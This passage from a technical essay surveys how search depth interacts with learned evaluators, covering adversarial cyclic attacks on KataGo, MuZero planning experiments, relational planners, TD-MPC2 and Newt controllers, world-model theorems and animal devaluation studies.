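|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

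In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Both this attack and the separately trained cyclic attack become much less effective as KataGo searches more. The cyclic attack's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo used eight times as many visits. More search can therefore defend well against some attacks, but other versions of the cyclic attack still worked at 65,536 visits.

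Defending against any one fixed attack was easy, but each defence covered too few variations. The new attacks changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it, and people who can defend against one version can easily handle the others. KataGo's evaluator had learned to score many of these positions correctly without learning whatever general rule people use. Training improved its accuracy on familiar attacks much more than its generality.

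### How a blind spot survives deep search

The bound in the previous section shrank with depth because of discounting, but Go has no discount, since a win counts the same however late it comes. If every leaf score is within $e$ of the true value, the highest or lowest of several such scores is also within $e$ of the true highest or lowest value, but not necessarily any closer. A minimax search can therefore be wrong by the full $e$ at any depth, unless it reaches finished games, whose results are exact.

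Averaging reduces independent errors. If 10,000 leaf values have independent errors of about 0.2, the error in their average is about 0.002. But if the evaluator overrates all 10,000 positions by 0.2 because they contain the same ring of stones, the average is still 0.2 too high. More visits help only if they reach positions that the evaluator scores correctly, such as those where the ring is about to be captured.

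The policy can make such positions hard to reach. KataGo uses the same network to predict its opponent's moves, and that network gives low probability to moves that attack the ring. Suppose the capture takes five particular moves by the opponent and the policy gives each a probability of 10%. If the search followed these probabilities, one visit in 100,000 would include all five moves. A search of 4,096 visits would probably miss the capture, and one of ten million would find it about 100 times. A real search also responds to the values it finds, but these don't direct more visits toward the capture until the search gets near it.

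KataGo's estimates of its winning chances fit this account. Wang and colleagues found that it typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the ring. More search made its estimates in the decisive positions more accurate.

Millions of training games didn't remove the error. KataGo's developer suggested this was because convolutional networks learn a local way of checking whether a group is safe, which fails for large rings. The transformer's losses are evidence against this explanation, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They think self-play is the more likely cause. Both sides in a training game use the same network, so neither tries to capture the ring and training doesn't correct the error.

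The adversary did best with only 128 to 600 visits per move, and more search didn't help. It beat KataGo because it had learned which positions KataGo misjudges, so a specialised evaluator with modest search beat a stronger evaluator with thousands of times more search.

### What engines can and cannot carry over

Within their game, engines are highly coherent. Even when KataGo loses to the cyclic attack, its moves fit the single goal of winning, because they would be reasonable if its ring of stones were safe. Its errors are systematic, so an opponent can exploit them reliably. The dithering transformer, by contrast, made moves that were each good but didn't lead to a win.

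Evaluators transfer poorly even between close variants of the same game. Fischer random chess uses the usual pieces and moves but shuffles the starting arrangement. When the developers of Stockfish 15.1 added positions from this variant to the evaluator's training, the engine gained up to 50 points in a version that shuffles each side separately, more than it gained in ordinary chess. The old evaluator still worked on the shuffled boards, but less well than it could have. A chess engine's evaluator can't be applied outside chess at all. AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one learning method, but it needed a newly trained network for each, so only the learning method was general.

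Changing an engine's goal means changing its evaluator. Reversing the sign of every score would probably be enough to make Stockfish lose on purpose to an opponent who is trying to win, since an estimate of who is winning also shows who is losing. The earlier objection to Wentworth used a different goal, keeping as many pawns as possible. Stockfish could pursue it by counting pawns at the end of the few moves it can search exhaustively, but it would need a new evaluator for anything further ahead. An engine like Leela would also need a new policy, because the old one would keep directing the search towards winning moves.

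## MuZero: what happens when search depth is varied

MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learns its own world model instead of relying on a game's rules. Researchers can vary its search and its world model separately, and test how well its learned values remain accurate in situations it rarely visits.

### Planning in a learned world model

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes three learned functions. The representation function turns recent observations, such as the last few frames of a video game, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function outputs a policy and a value from a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a board position.

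MuZero chooses an action by running Monte Carlo tree search on hidden states, using the dynamics function in place of the rules. If a line of three actions has predicted rewards $r^1$, $r^2$ and $r^3$ and ends in a hidden state with value $v^3$, the search scores the line as $r^1 + \gamma r^2 + \gamma^2 r^3 + \gamma^3 v^3$.

In training, MuZero takes a stretch of past play, feeds the actions it really took through the dynamics function for $K = 5$ steps, and adjusts all three functions to reduce

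$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r_t^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v_t^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}_t^k)\right]$$

plus a penalty on large weights. Each $\ell$ measures the gap between a target and a prediction. The reward target $u$ is the reward that MuZero received, and the policy target $\pi$ comes from the search. In video games, the value target $z$ adds up the real rewards of the next $n$ steps and then the search's own estimate of what follows. Nothing here requires a hidden state to resemble the screen or the board, so the model can ignore anything that doesn't affect rewards, values or policies.

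MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. In Go, it benefited from searches up to 100 times longer than those in its training. In Atari, scores levelled off at about 100 simulations (rounds of search) per move, and the policy did well even without search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had already learned what search would add, and that the world model was less accurate in Atari than in Go.

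### What search contributed on eight tasks

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) investigated this more systematically in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Minipacman with randomly generated mazes, Sokoban, 9×9 Go, and three tasks with simulated bodies, which were swinging up and balancing a double pendulum (Acrobot), making Cheetah run, and making Humanoid stand.

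MuZero uses search to produce training targets, to choose actions during training and to choose actions when tested. Hamrick and colleagues compared versions that used deep search for only some of these. The minimal version looked one step ahead to produce its targets, and always acted on its policy alone. On a scale where 0% is an untrained network and 100% is the full MuZero, the minimal version had a median score of 46.7%. The other versions below also acted without search when tested:

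| Task | Deep search for acting in training only | Deep search for targets only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 27.7% | −0.1% | 32.6% |
| Cheetah | 75.7% | 88.8% | 94.8% |
| Humanoid | 86.2% | 77.3% | 87.7% |
| Hero | 109.4% | 91.9% | 100.3% |
| Ms. Pacman | 57.7% | 46.0% | 92.5% |
| Minipacman | 104.9% | 67.6% | 96.8% |
| Sokoban | 0.0% | 69.4% | 88.1% |
| 9×9 Go | 34.5% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
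| Median | 66.7% | 68.5% | 90.3% |

Using search throughout training therefore closed most of the gap between the minimal version and the full one, even though the agent didn't search when tested. Adding search at test time brought the score to 100%, by definition. Most of this gain came from Acrobot and Go. In Go, test-time search raised the win rate against Pachi, a program that plays at a strong amateur level, from 40% to 72%.

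In a separate test on the seven tasks other than Go, fully trained MuZero agents scored a median of 7.4 percentage points more with search than without it. With 625 simulations per move instead of the usual 10 to 50, the median score was 4.7 points lower.

Hamrick and colleagues also limited the depth of the search tree in training to one, two, three or five steps, kept the number of simulations the same, and tested the resulting policies without search. Depth made little difference on most tasks. Two steps were enough for reasonable performance even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees did better on both, and on Acrobot and Ms. Pacman. In Minipacman, deeper trees led to worse policies.

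Two steps of search probably work so well partly because search wasn't the agents' only source of foresight. The value targets included 10 steps of real rewards in Sokoban and the Atari games, and 30 to 50 on the three body-control tasks. The estimate added at the end of those steps had also been trained on later rewards. The result shows that training needs little search depth on these tasks, but it doesn't show how much depth helps when the agent chooses an action.

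The number of simulations per move in training mattered more than search depth. Agents trained with very few simulations generally did worse, though two per move were enough to learn Ms. Pacman well. On many tasks, too many simulations also worsened performance.

### A perfect model and a different planner

Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned world model with an exact one, the environment's own simulator, and gave the trained agents 25, 125 or 625 simulations. The median gain was only about 2 points, which suggests that errors in the learned model were not what limited search. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled with 625 simulations, but the simulator contains information that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

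Changing the planner to breadth-first search had a much larger effect. This search tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Hamrick and colleagues' version then picked the action with the highest score and ignored the policy. Performance dropped sharply with any amount of this search, even with the exact simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations with the exact simulator give one step of lookahead, using a learned value function. An agent that planned this way did far worse than one that just followed its policy.

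The value function was trained on situations that MuZero reached in its own play, which included few that follow actions MuZero would almost never take. Breadth-first search scores those situations too, and one large overestimate can decide the move. The overrated side passage in the earlier map example caused the same kind of failure. Monte Carlo tree search mostly avoids this failure because the policy steers the search towards familiar actions.

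The learned world model has a similar weakness. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) compared the model's predictions with the true rewards for every possible sequence of four or eight actions on three tasks. Errors were larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. To test the model without the value estimates, they replaced those estimates with random play inside the model. Search then failed completely in the games Lunar Lander and Breakout unless the policy guided it. With that guidance, search improved on the policy in Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. The policy thus keeps the search where the values and the model are reliable, but this makes it harder to find a good plan that differs from what the agent already does.

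### New mazes and new rewards

One might expect search to help most with transfer, since an agent can work out the consequences of its actions in a place it has never seen. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Some of the new mazes came from the same random generator as the training mazes, and others had the standard hand-made layout.

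With the learned world model, more search improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations, then performance dropped sharply. Searching with the exact simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes. But the gains levelled off far below the score of an agent trained directly on the kind of maze used in the test, and performance began to fall at 3,125 simulations. The simulator was perfect, so the remaining errors came from the policy and value function. A larger search tries more of the actions to which the policy gives low probability, which makes it more like breadth-first search.

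*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) found a larger benefit on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. After training on 500 levels of each game, MuZero scored 0.50 on new levels, out of a maximum of 1, while a similar agent with no world model scored 0.36. But part of this gain didn't require planning. When the second agent learned a world model but never planned with it, its score rose to 0.45, presumably because learning to predict gave the network better internal representations. MuZero's own score rose to 0.64 when it was trained more directly to predict its future hidden states.

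MuZero had more difficulty with new rewards. Anand and colleagues trained it on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, and it succeeded 97.6% of the time. On unfamiliar tasks with the same arm, it succeeded 26.5% of the time without further training, compared with 6.8% for the agent without a world model. When the agents were trained on 45 tasks instead, MuZero succeeded on new ones 17.7% of the time and the agent without a world model 10.8%. This is only a partial test of retargeting, because the agents received no description of the new reward and had to work out what to do from what they saw.

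### Does a good evaluator make search unnecessary?

Hamrick and colleagues end by asking what the model and search add when an agent faces a new situation. In hard environments, search fails without a good policy or value function to guide it, even if the world model is perfect. So if the policy and value function don't generalise to the new situation, the agent won't either, but if they do, the agent can already act well there without searching.

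In a new situation, an evaluator can be good enough to guide a search but make too many mistakes to be relied on without one. The puzzle is less sharp in this middle case than when the evaluator either works or doesn't. Minipacman gave only weak evidence of such a case. Classical planning is a better test, because the world model is exact and researchers can make the problems much larger than those in training.

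A classical planning problem lists some objects, the facts that hold at the start, the actions available and the facts that must hold at the end. In Blocksworld, for example, the objects are blocks, the facts include which block is on which, and the goal is a particular arrangement. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, trained an evaluator and a search together on such problems. Their evaluator $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, where every step costs 1. The search keeps a list of all the options it has found but not yet tried, anywhere in the tree, and next tries the one with the highest

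$$f(s,a) = g(s) + 2\,Q(s,a)$$

where $g(s)$ is minus the number of steps taken to reach $s$. The evaluator then learns from all the options the search tried, including dead ends, and guides the next search.

The evaluator is a relational neural network that passes messages between objects that appear in the same fact. It applies the same learned rules to any number of objects, so it can handle problems of any size. The goal is part of its input, so one Blocksworld network can evaluate states for any goal arrangement of blocks without retraining. This is a form of retargeting, though each kind of problem needs its own network.

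### What transferred to larger problems

The Blocksworld training problems had at most 29 blocks, and the largest test problem had 488. The trained network solved all 90 test problems without search, by taking the highest-scoring action each time. With search, it solved 79% of them. The table gives the share of test problems solved in six of the ten domains and the average over all ten. It also includes Lifted HER, which uses the same type of network but learns by exploring one move at a time, and LAMA, a strong conventional planner that does not learn.

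| Domain | Learned with search, tested without | Learned and tested with search | Lifted HER | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100% | 79% | 98% | 61% |
| Spanner | 100% | 27% | 97% | 33% |
| Transport | 73% | 57% | 96% | 77% |
| Satellite | 61% | 33% | 56% | 100% |
| Floortile | 20% | 28% | 0% | 13% |
| Sokoban | 14% | 32% | 8% | 44% |
| Average of all ten | 62.0% | 47.1% | 61.7% | 62.5% |

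Search at test time did worse than no search in eight of the ten domains. Search wasn't clearly necessary in training either, since Lifted HER did about as well on average. The relational network, which both methods share, probably accounts for most of the transfer to larger problems. These figures come from the best of five training runs, and the results varied between runs. Across all five runs in Blocksworld, the network averaged 83% without search and 72% with it.

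Search did badly partly because there were so many options. The hardest problem in one domain has over 46 million possible first actions, and the search had to stop after trying 10,000 options or after an hour. The other reason is that the evaluator is better at comparing actions within one situation than at comparing different situations. Suppose two actions in the same situation actually need 60 and 62 more steps, but the network estimates 40 and 42. An agent without search still picks the better one. But a search also considers options in other situations, and it may prefer both actions to an option that the network correctly estimates at 50. How well an evaluator generalizes therefore depends on what it is comparing, since a network may still rank actions correctly on larger problems where its estimates of distance are wrong.

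On puzzles that stayed the same size, search helped a lot. In a Sokoban set with four boxes, the network solved 681 of 1,000 new puzzles alone and all 1,000 with search, trying 207 options on average. Search also helped with transfer in PushWorld, a related puzzle with objects of various shapes. Aichmüller and colleagues trained a network on randomly generated puzzles and tested it on 63 harder ones designed by hand. It solved 5 alone and 48 with search. LAMA solved 60 but examined about 30 times as many options on the puzzles that both solved.

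In PushWorld, the evaluator generalised too poorly to act alone but well enough to direct a search, a middle case that the puzzle leaves out. It may have guided search better than MuZero's value function does because it had learned from the poor options its own searches tried, while MuZero learns only from situations it actually reaches.

The training method can also fail altogether. On a 5×5 sliding-tile puzzle, the search never found a solution during training, so the evaluator had no successes to learn from and solved none of the test puzzles.

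Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, provide more direct evidence that an evaluator needs to learn about bad actions. They trained networks to score actions, using only an optimal planner's choices as examples. The networks predicted the cost of those choices well but gave nearly the same score to every other action, and in Blocksworld the best one handled problems only up to size 5. When they added a penalty for scoring other actions as highly as the planner's choice, the same network reached size 54. On competition problems from seven domains, the best version solved 59.7% without any lookahead, while a network that evaluated situations and looked one step ahead solved 27.0%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because only the first network had the extra training on bad actions.

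A short search can still help if it gives the evaluator a manageable set of options to compare. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a search that discards any situation containing no new fact, or no new simplified version of one. The network then scores the remaining situations together and picks one to move to, which may be several actions away. The method outperformed LAMA and earlier learned planners on the competition problems.

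## TD-MPC2 and Newt: short lookahead across many control tasks

MuZero's search picks from a list of possible actions, but most robot controllers have no such list because each joint can apply any force within a range. Hansen, Su and Wang's *TD-MPC2* (2023) describes a planner for these problems that succeeds their 2022 method. The planner searches only three steps ahead and uses a learned value function to estimate the rewards after that. A single network trained this way can perform 80 tasks with several different simulated robots, which makes it the clearest engineered example of short lookahead combined with a broad evaluator.

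### How the controller makes one decision

TD-MPC2 uses model predictive control, in which a controller plans a short sequence of actions, executes only the first and then plans again. Each decision has six steps:

1. Encode: a network turns the observation, such as the robot's joint angles and speeds, into a hidden state of 512 numbers.
2. Sample: the planner draws about 500 random sequences of three actions, centred on its current best guess. A learned policy supplies 24 of the candidates.
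3. Roll out: for each sequence, the learned world model predicts the next three hidden states and the rewards along the way.
4. Score: the planner adds up the rewards and the value function's estimate for the final hidden state.
5. Refine: the planner moves its best guess to a weighted average of the 64 best sequences and goes back to step 2, for six rounds in all (eight for robots with many joints).
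6. Execute: the robot performs the first action. The rest of the plan, shifted by one step, becomes the starting guess for the next decision.

The score of a sequence is

$$\hat{Q}(z_t, a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}) = \sum_{u=0}^{H-1} \gamma^u R(z_{t+u}, a_{t+u}) + \gamma^H Q(z_{t+H}, a_{t+H})$$

where $z$ is a hidden state, $R$ the predicted reward, $Q$ the value function and $H = 3$. Evers (2026), in *EfficientTDMPC*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, notes that the program takes the last action, $a_{t+H}$, from the policy.

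Without the value term, a running robot might lunge forward for speed and fall over on the fourth step. The value term lets the controller account for rewards far beyond the three steps it searches. Many of the tasks use a discount factor of 0.99, so a robot that earned 1 point at every step would have a total discounted reward of 100. The three searched steps would account for 2.97 of this, and the value function would supply the other 97.03. An episode of these tasks lasts 500 decisions, and the controller never plans more than three at a time. It keeps pursuing the same task because the same value function scores every plan.

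### From 80 tasks to 200

Hansen and colleagues trained the 80-task network on 545 million steps of recorded experience from 240 single-task agents. Fifty of the tasks involve a robot arm, and the rest include walking, running and balancing. On a scale from 0 to 100, a network with 1 million parameters scored 16.0, one with 48 million scored 68.0, and the largest, with 317 million, scored 70.6.

Each task has its own learned code of 96 numbers, which every part of the network receives as input, including the value function. Swapping the code gives the agent a different goal, which it pursues with the same world model and planner. This is retargeting, but it only works among tasks the network has trained on, because a new task has no code yet.

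*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) replaced the codes with written instructions, such as "Push the soccer ball to the goal location". Its agent, Newt, has 20 million parameters and still plans three steps ahead. Newt began with 10 to 40 demonstrations of each of 200 tasks and then practised all the tasks together for 100 million steps. It scored 0.44 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.37 for a version without instructions. The instructions helped most on tasks where the observations don't show which object the robot should move.

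The same paper compares Newt with 200 TD-MPC2 agents, each trained on one task. The table gives scores for five of the ten task groups. The step counts are totals over all 200 tasks.

| Group | Tasks | Newt, 100 million steps | Separate agents, 100 million | Separate agents, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill3 (mostly robot arms) | 36 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Meta-World (one robot arm) | 49 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
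| DMControl (various bodies) | 21 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| MuJoCo (various bodies) | 6 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Atari games | 27 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| All ten groups | 200 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

With the same amount of practice, Newt did worse than the separate agents in every group, even though it also had the demonstrations. So far, covering more goals has made these agents less competent at each one. The gap was smallest for ManiSkill3, where many tasks share a robot and a type of movement. Hansen and colleagues suspect that Newt did poorly on Atari because the games have little in common beyond their controls. The comparison isn't quite even, because the separate agents' 200 networks can together store more than Newt's single network.

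### What planning adds to the policy

The learned policy can also control the robot without planning. Hansen and colleagues compared Newt with and without planning on all 200 tasks. It did better with planning in most groups of tasks, but the policy alone did better on the MuJoCo tasks. Evers also describes the planner's actions as much stronger than the policy's, especially for robots with many joints.

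MuZero lost little on most tasks when it acted without search. One possible reason for the difference is that MuZero's policy learns to imitate its search, while TD-MPC2's policy learns only to choose actions that the value function rates highly. Newt's training adds some imitation of planned actions, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Planning can also make an agent worse if its evaluator is inaccurate. Just after Newt learned from the demonstrations, its value function was still inaccurate, and planning performed worse than the policy. Hansen and colleagues therefore kept the planner close to the policy at first and gradually removed this constraint over the first 12% of training.

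The Newt paper also tests how much Newt depends on replanning. On eight tasks, Newt made one plan of 24 or 48 steps and carried it out without new observations. On the four tasks with 24-step plans, it kept 82% of its normal performance after 8 steps and 60% after 24. On the four with 48-step plans, it kept 44% after 16 steps and 24% after 48. The paper describes this as closely matching normal control on most tasks, but Newt stayed above 80% of its normal performance to the end on only two of the eight. The world model can predict much further ahead than the three steps it was trained on, but the controller needs new observations to keep performing well.

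### Tasks outside the training set

Hansen and colleagues trained a TD-MPC2 network on 70 tasks and then let it practise each of ten others. After 20,000 steps of practice, it scored about twice as high as a network that started from scratch. Newt transferred somewhat better. On 20 unfamiliar tasks, some with unfamiliar robots, it scored 0.19 before any practice, compared with 0.01 for an untrained network. After 100,000 steps of practice on each task, Newt scored 0.87 and the network that started untrained scored 0.48.

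Newt's response to unfamiliar words shows why its initial score was low. In six tasks, the robot had to push an object that was not in the training tasks. It succeeded 0.3% of the time when the instruction named the object correctly, and 21% of the time when the instruction called it a cube, a word that appeared in its training. Newt therefore had some of the skill it needed, but the correct instruction didn't trigger it. When the robot had to pick up an unfamiliar object, however, it succeeded 10.5% of the time with the correct name and never with "cube".

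Newt was trained on only one fixed instruction for each of its 200 tasks, and Hansen and colleagues consider language the current bottleneck for new tasks. An evaluator that takes the goal as an input has to generalise over descriptions of goals as well as situations, and Newt's evaluator did this poorly.

### How planners exploit errors in learned values

Search tends to find overrated plans, like the side passage in the earlier map example. Evers explains that in TD-MPC-style planners, the overestimate can come from the world model, the reward predictions or the value function.

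If the robot carries out an action whose value was overestimated, the result enters the training data and can correct the estimate. This correction can fail in BMPC, a 2025 variant that trains its policy to imitate the planner. BMPC regularly reruns the planner on old situations to keep the examples up to date. The robot never carries out these new plans, so the policy may learn from a mistaken plan without any experience to correct it.

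Evers tested three changes to BMPC:

- An ensemble of world models: the planner rolls each sequence out in several separately initialised models and averages the results, so an error in one model counts for less.
- Averaging over depths: the planner scores a sequence after one step, after two and so on, using the value function each time, and averages the scores.
- A penalty for uncertainty: when the planner produces examples for the policy, it maximises $\hat{Q} - \beta\hat{\sigma}$, where $\hat{\sigma}$ measures how much the ensemble's estimates disagree and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

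Averaging over depths can help, as the side passage shows. The correct route scores 7.29 at every depth. The side passage scores 0 after one step, 0 after two and 14.58 after three, an average of 4.86. A three-step agent that averaged the scores would therefore take the correct route.

In the thesis, neither the ensemble nor averaging over depths produced a statistically significant gain alone. The penalty, which needs the ensemble to measure disagreement, did. A moderate penalty helped a simulated humanoid walk, but a large one made a simulated dog run worse. However, *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the same method, reports that all three changes contribute significantly. In both the thesis and the paper, the full method, which also includes changes to the training procedure, clearly beats BMPC. In the paper, it reached BMPC's final performance with 57% fewer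 steps of practice.

Hansen and colleagues had found a similar pattern with a 19-million-parameter version of the 80-task TD-MPC2 agent. Penalising plans on which its value functions disagreed raised the score from 56.5 to 62.0, but a penalty ten times larger lowered it to 44.1. A heavy penalty probably rules out too many good plans along with the overrated ones. Penalising disagreement also can't correct an error that all the value functions share.

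### What breadth over goals requires

TD-MPC2 and Newt have world models because their designers built them in. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent cannot be competent at many goals without a world model.

A goal in their proof is a series of up to $n$ sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, such as reaching the workshop, then picking up a spanner, then returning. A goal can also offer a choice between two or more such series. The agent has failure rate $\delta$ if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. For example, if the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

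The proof also assumes that:

- there are finitely many situations and at least two actions
- the agent can get from any situation to any other
- the probabilities of what happens after each action never change
- the agent observes its situation fully and doesn't choose at random.

Let $P$ be the true probability that a particular action in a particular situation leads to a particular next situation. Someone who can only give the agent goals and watch its choices can then work out an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

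$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to have the agent choose between two mutually exclusive goals and see which it pursues. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version. Suppose a robot's grip works 70% of the time. An experimenter asks it to grip an object ten times and achieve either exactly $r$ successes or exactly $r+1$, and its first action shows which it has chosen. An agent that always picks the more likely option chooses $r+1$ for every $r$ up to 6, and switches to $r$ at 7. The switching point gives an estimated success rate of $(7 + 0.5)/(10 + 1)$, or about 0.68, without the agent having to state a probability.

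For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound of Richens and colleagues on the error in the estimated probability is 0.75 at $n = 2$, 0.25 at $n = 10$ and 0.07 at $n = 100$. The bound at $n = 2$ is uninformative, since an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be off by more than 0.5. Even an unreliable agent must encode an accurate model if its goals are long enough. For example, the bound is also 0.07 for an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 1,000 sub-goals.

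For rare events, the bound can be larger than the event's probability. If an action has a 1% chance of causing an accident, the bound at $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$ is 0.015. An agent could therefore meet this standard even if its policy gave no sign that the accident can happen.

Richens and colleagues also tested agents that violated their theorem's central assumption. In a random environment with 20 situations and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The models recovered from these agents were still fairly accurate on average, and their average error shrank as the goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem gives for the worst case.

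The result does not extend to purely myopic agents, whose goals all concern the next situation. Richens and colleagues constructed a myopic agent that stays optimal whatever value a given transition probability has, so that probability can't be inferred from its choices. "Myopic" here describes the agent's goals, not its lookahead depth, so the theorem still applies to an agent that searches one step but has accurate values for long series of sub-goals.

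### Does the agent have to search?

Richens and colleagues state that the theorem proves a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A table that listed the best action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without any lookahead. Someone could work out the transition probabilities from the table, but the agent would only look up its next action. The theorem's $n$ counts sub-goals, each of which may take any number of actions to reach, so it isn't a number of search steps.

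An agent that is competent at many long goals therefore needs information about what its actions lead to, but that information can be in its value function and policy instead of a model that it searches. This supports the idea that an agent with a general enough evaluator needs little search. It also means that such an evaluator is hard to learn, because learning it takes at least as much information as learning how the world works.

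The theorem doesn't apply directly to TD-MPC2 or Newt, because their simulated robots move through a continuous range of positions and their training tasks are not arbitrary series of sub-goals. Newt's competence also varies widely, with scores ranging from 0.69 on one group of tasks to 0.13 on another.

### Agents that are competent in only part of their world

Lu and colleagues argue that real agents are always uneven in this way. They prove that if a suboptimal agent chooses actions based only on its current situation and goal, then for any failure rate below 1, there is some long goal on which it fails more often. Small shortfalls can multiply when a goal has many steps. If an agent's chance of achieving a sub-goal is 1% below the best possible, and it must repeat that sub-goal 230 times, its overall chance of success is only about a tenth of the best possible. The theorem of Richens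 and colleagues can still hold up to a fixed number of sub-goals, but a single weak point may make the failure rate $\delta$ so large that the bound is not very informative.

Their refinement considers one transition at a time. The experimenter uses only goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition, like the gripping task, and the agent needs a low failure rate only on those. If $\delta$ is below 0.5 and the agent passes the test, then

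$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this gives 0.24, 0.09 and 0.04 at $n = 2$, 10 and 100, so much shorter goals are enough to establish what the agent has learned. But the second term doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, so in this example the original bound is tighter beyond about 530 sub-goals.

The test also needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide whether the agent passes. It can therefore show where an agent's knowledge is correct, but it can't reveal facts the experimenter doesn't already have. Lu and colleagues prove that some outside reference is necessary. If an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can always construct a false world model in which the same behaviour would count as competent, and someone who saw only the behaviour could not rule that model out.

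They tried the method on agents in a maze with 625 cells. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, an agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agent wandered and often got stuck in loops. These agents planned their routes by searching a learned map, so the experiment shows that the test can locate gaps in such a map, but not whether an agent that passes the test searches at all.

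## People and animals: short planning over learned values

Someone watching a rat press a lever for food can't tell whether the rat expects the food or is repeating an action that was rewarded before. Psychologists call the action *goal-directed* if it depends on what the animal believes the action will lead to and how much it wants that outcome now, and a *habit* if it is only a repetition of what was rewarded. This is narrower than the general meaning of "goal-directed", since a habit can serve a single goal very consistently as long as nothing changes.

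The devaluation test separates the two. An experimenter trains an animal to perform an action for a reward, makes the reward unwanted, and then checks, without further training, whether the animal still performs the action.

In the classic version, Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type for free, using sugar pellets and grain pellets (*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, 1981; procedure described in Perez and Dickinson, *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, 2019). After training, they took the lever away and made the rats ill after eating one type, until the rats refused it. This was the food the rats had worked for in the experimental group and the free food in the control group.

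When the lever came back, it delivered nothing, so the rats couldn't learn during the test that pressing now brought a food they disliked. The experimental group still pressed less than the control group. Illness alone doesn't explain this, because both groups had been ill and a later test found their aversions about equally strong. The rats must have combined what they had learned separately, that pressing brings this pellet and that this pellet is now bad. In the earlier map example, agents that relied on stored values could not do this when the large prize became worthless.

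### When does practice produce a habit?

According to de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, rats work less for a devalued food after moderate training, but after extensive training they can fail the test and keep pressing for it.

The type of training also affects whether rats form habits. Rats tend to remain sensitive to devaluation if every press has the same chance of producing a pellet, but they tend to form habits if a new pellet becomes available only after some time has passed, even when the experimenters match the number of pellets per press. Perez and Dickinson think this is because of how closely the rate of reward follows the rate of pressing. Pressing twice as fast brings twice as much food in the first arrangement, while in the second, pressing faster soon stops bringing more.

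Habits have proved much harder to produce in people. A 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues seemed to succeed. People who had practised for three days kept pressing a key for a snack after eating their fill of it, whereas those who had practised for one day cut back. De Wit and colleagues then failed to find an effect of practice in five experiments, two of which repeated Tricomi's task. In another, students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild shocks to their wrists, and the experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Students who had practised each response 33 times showed no stronger habit than those who had practised it twice.

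In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for some reported habits. They used money instead of snacks, and devalued one response by making it lose money. Among 107 students, three days of practice produced no more habitual responding than one, and most students adjusted to the change. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the new instructions. Similarly, in two earlier snack experiments, people seemed more habitual when eating the snack had done less to reduce its appeal, so some of them probably still wanted it.

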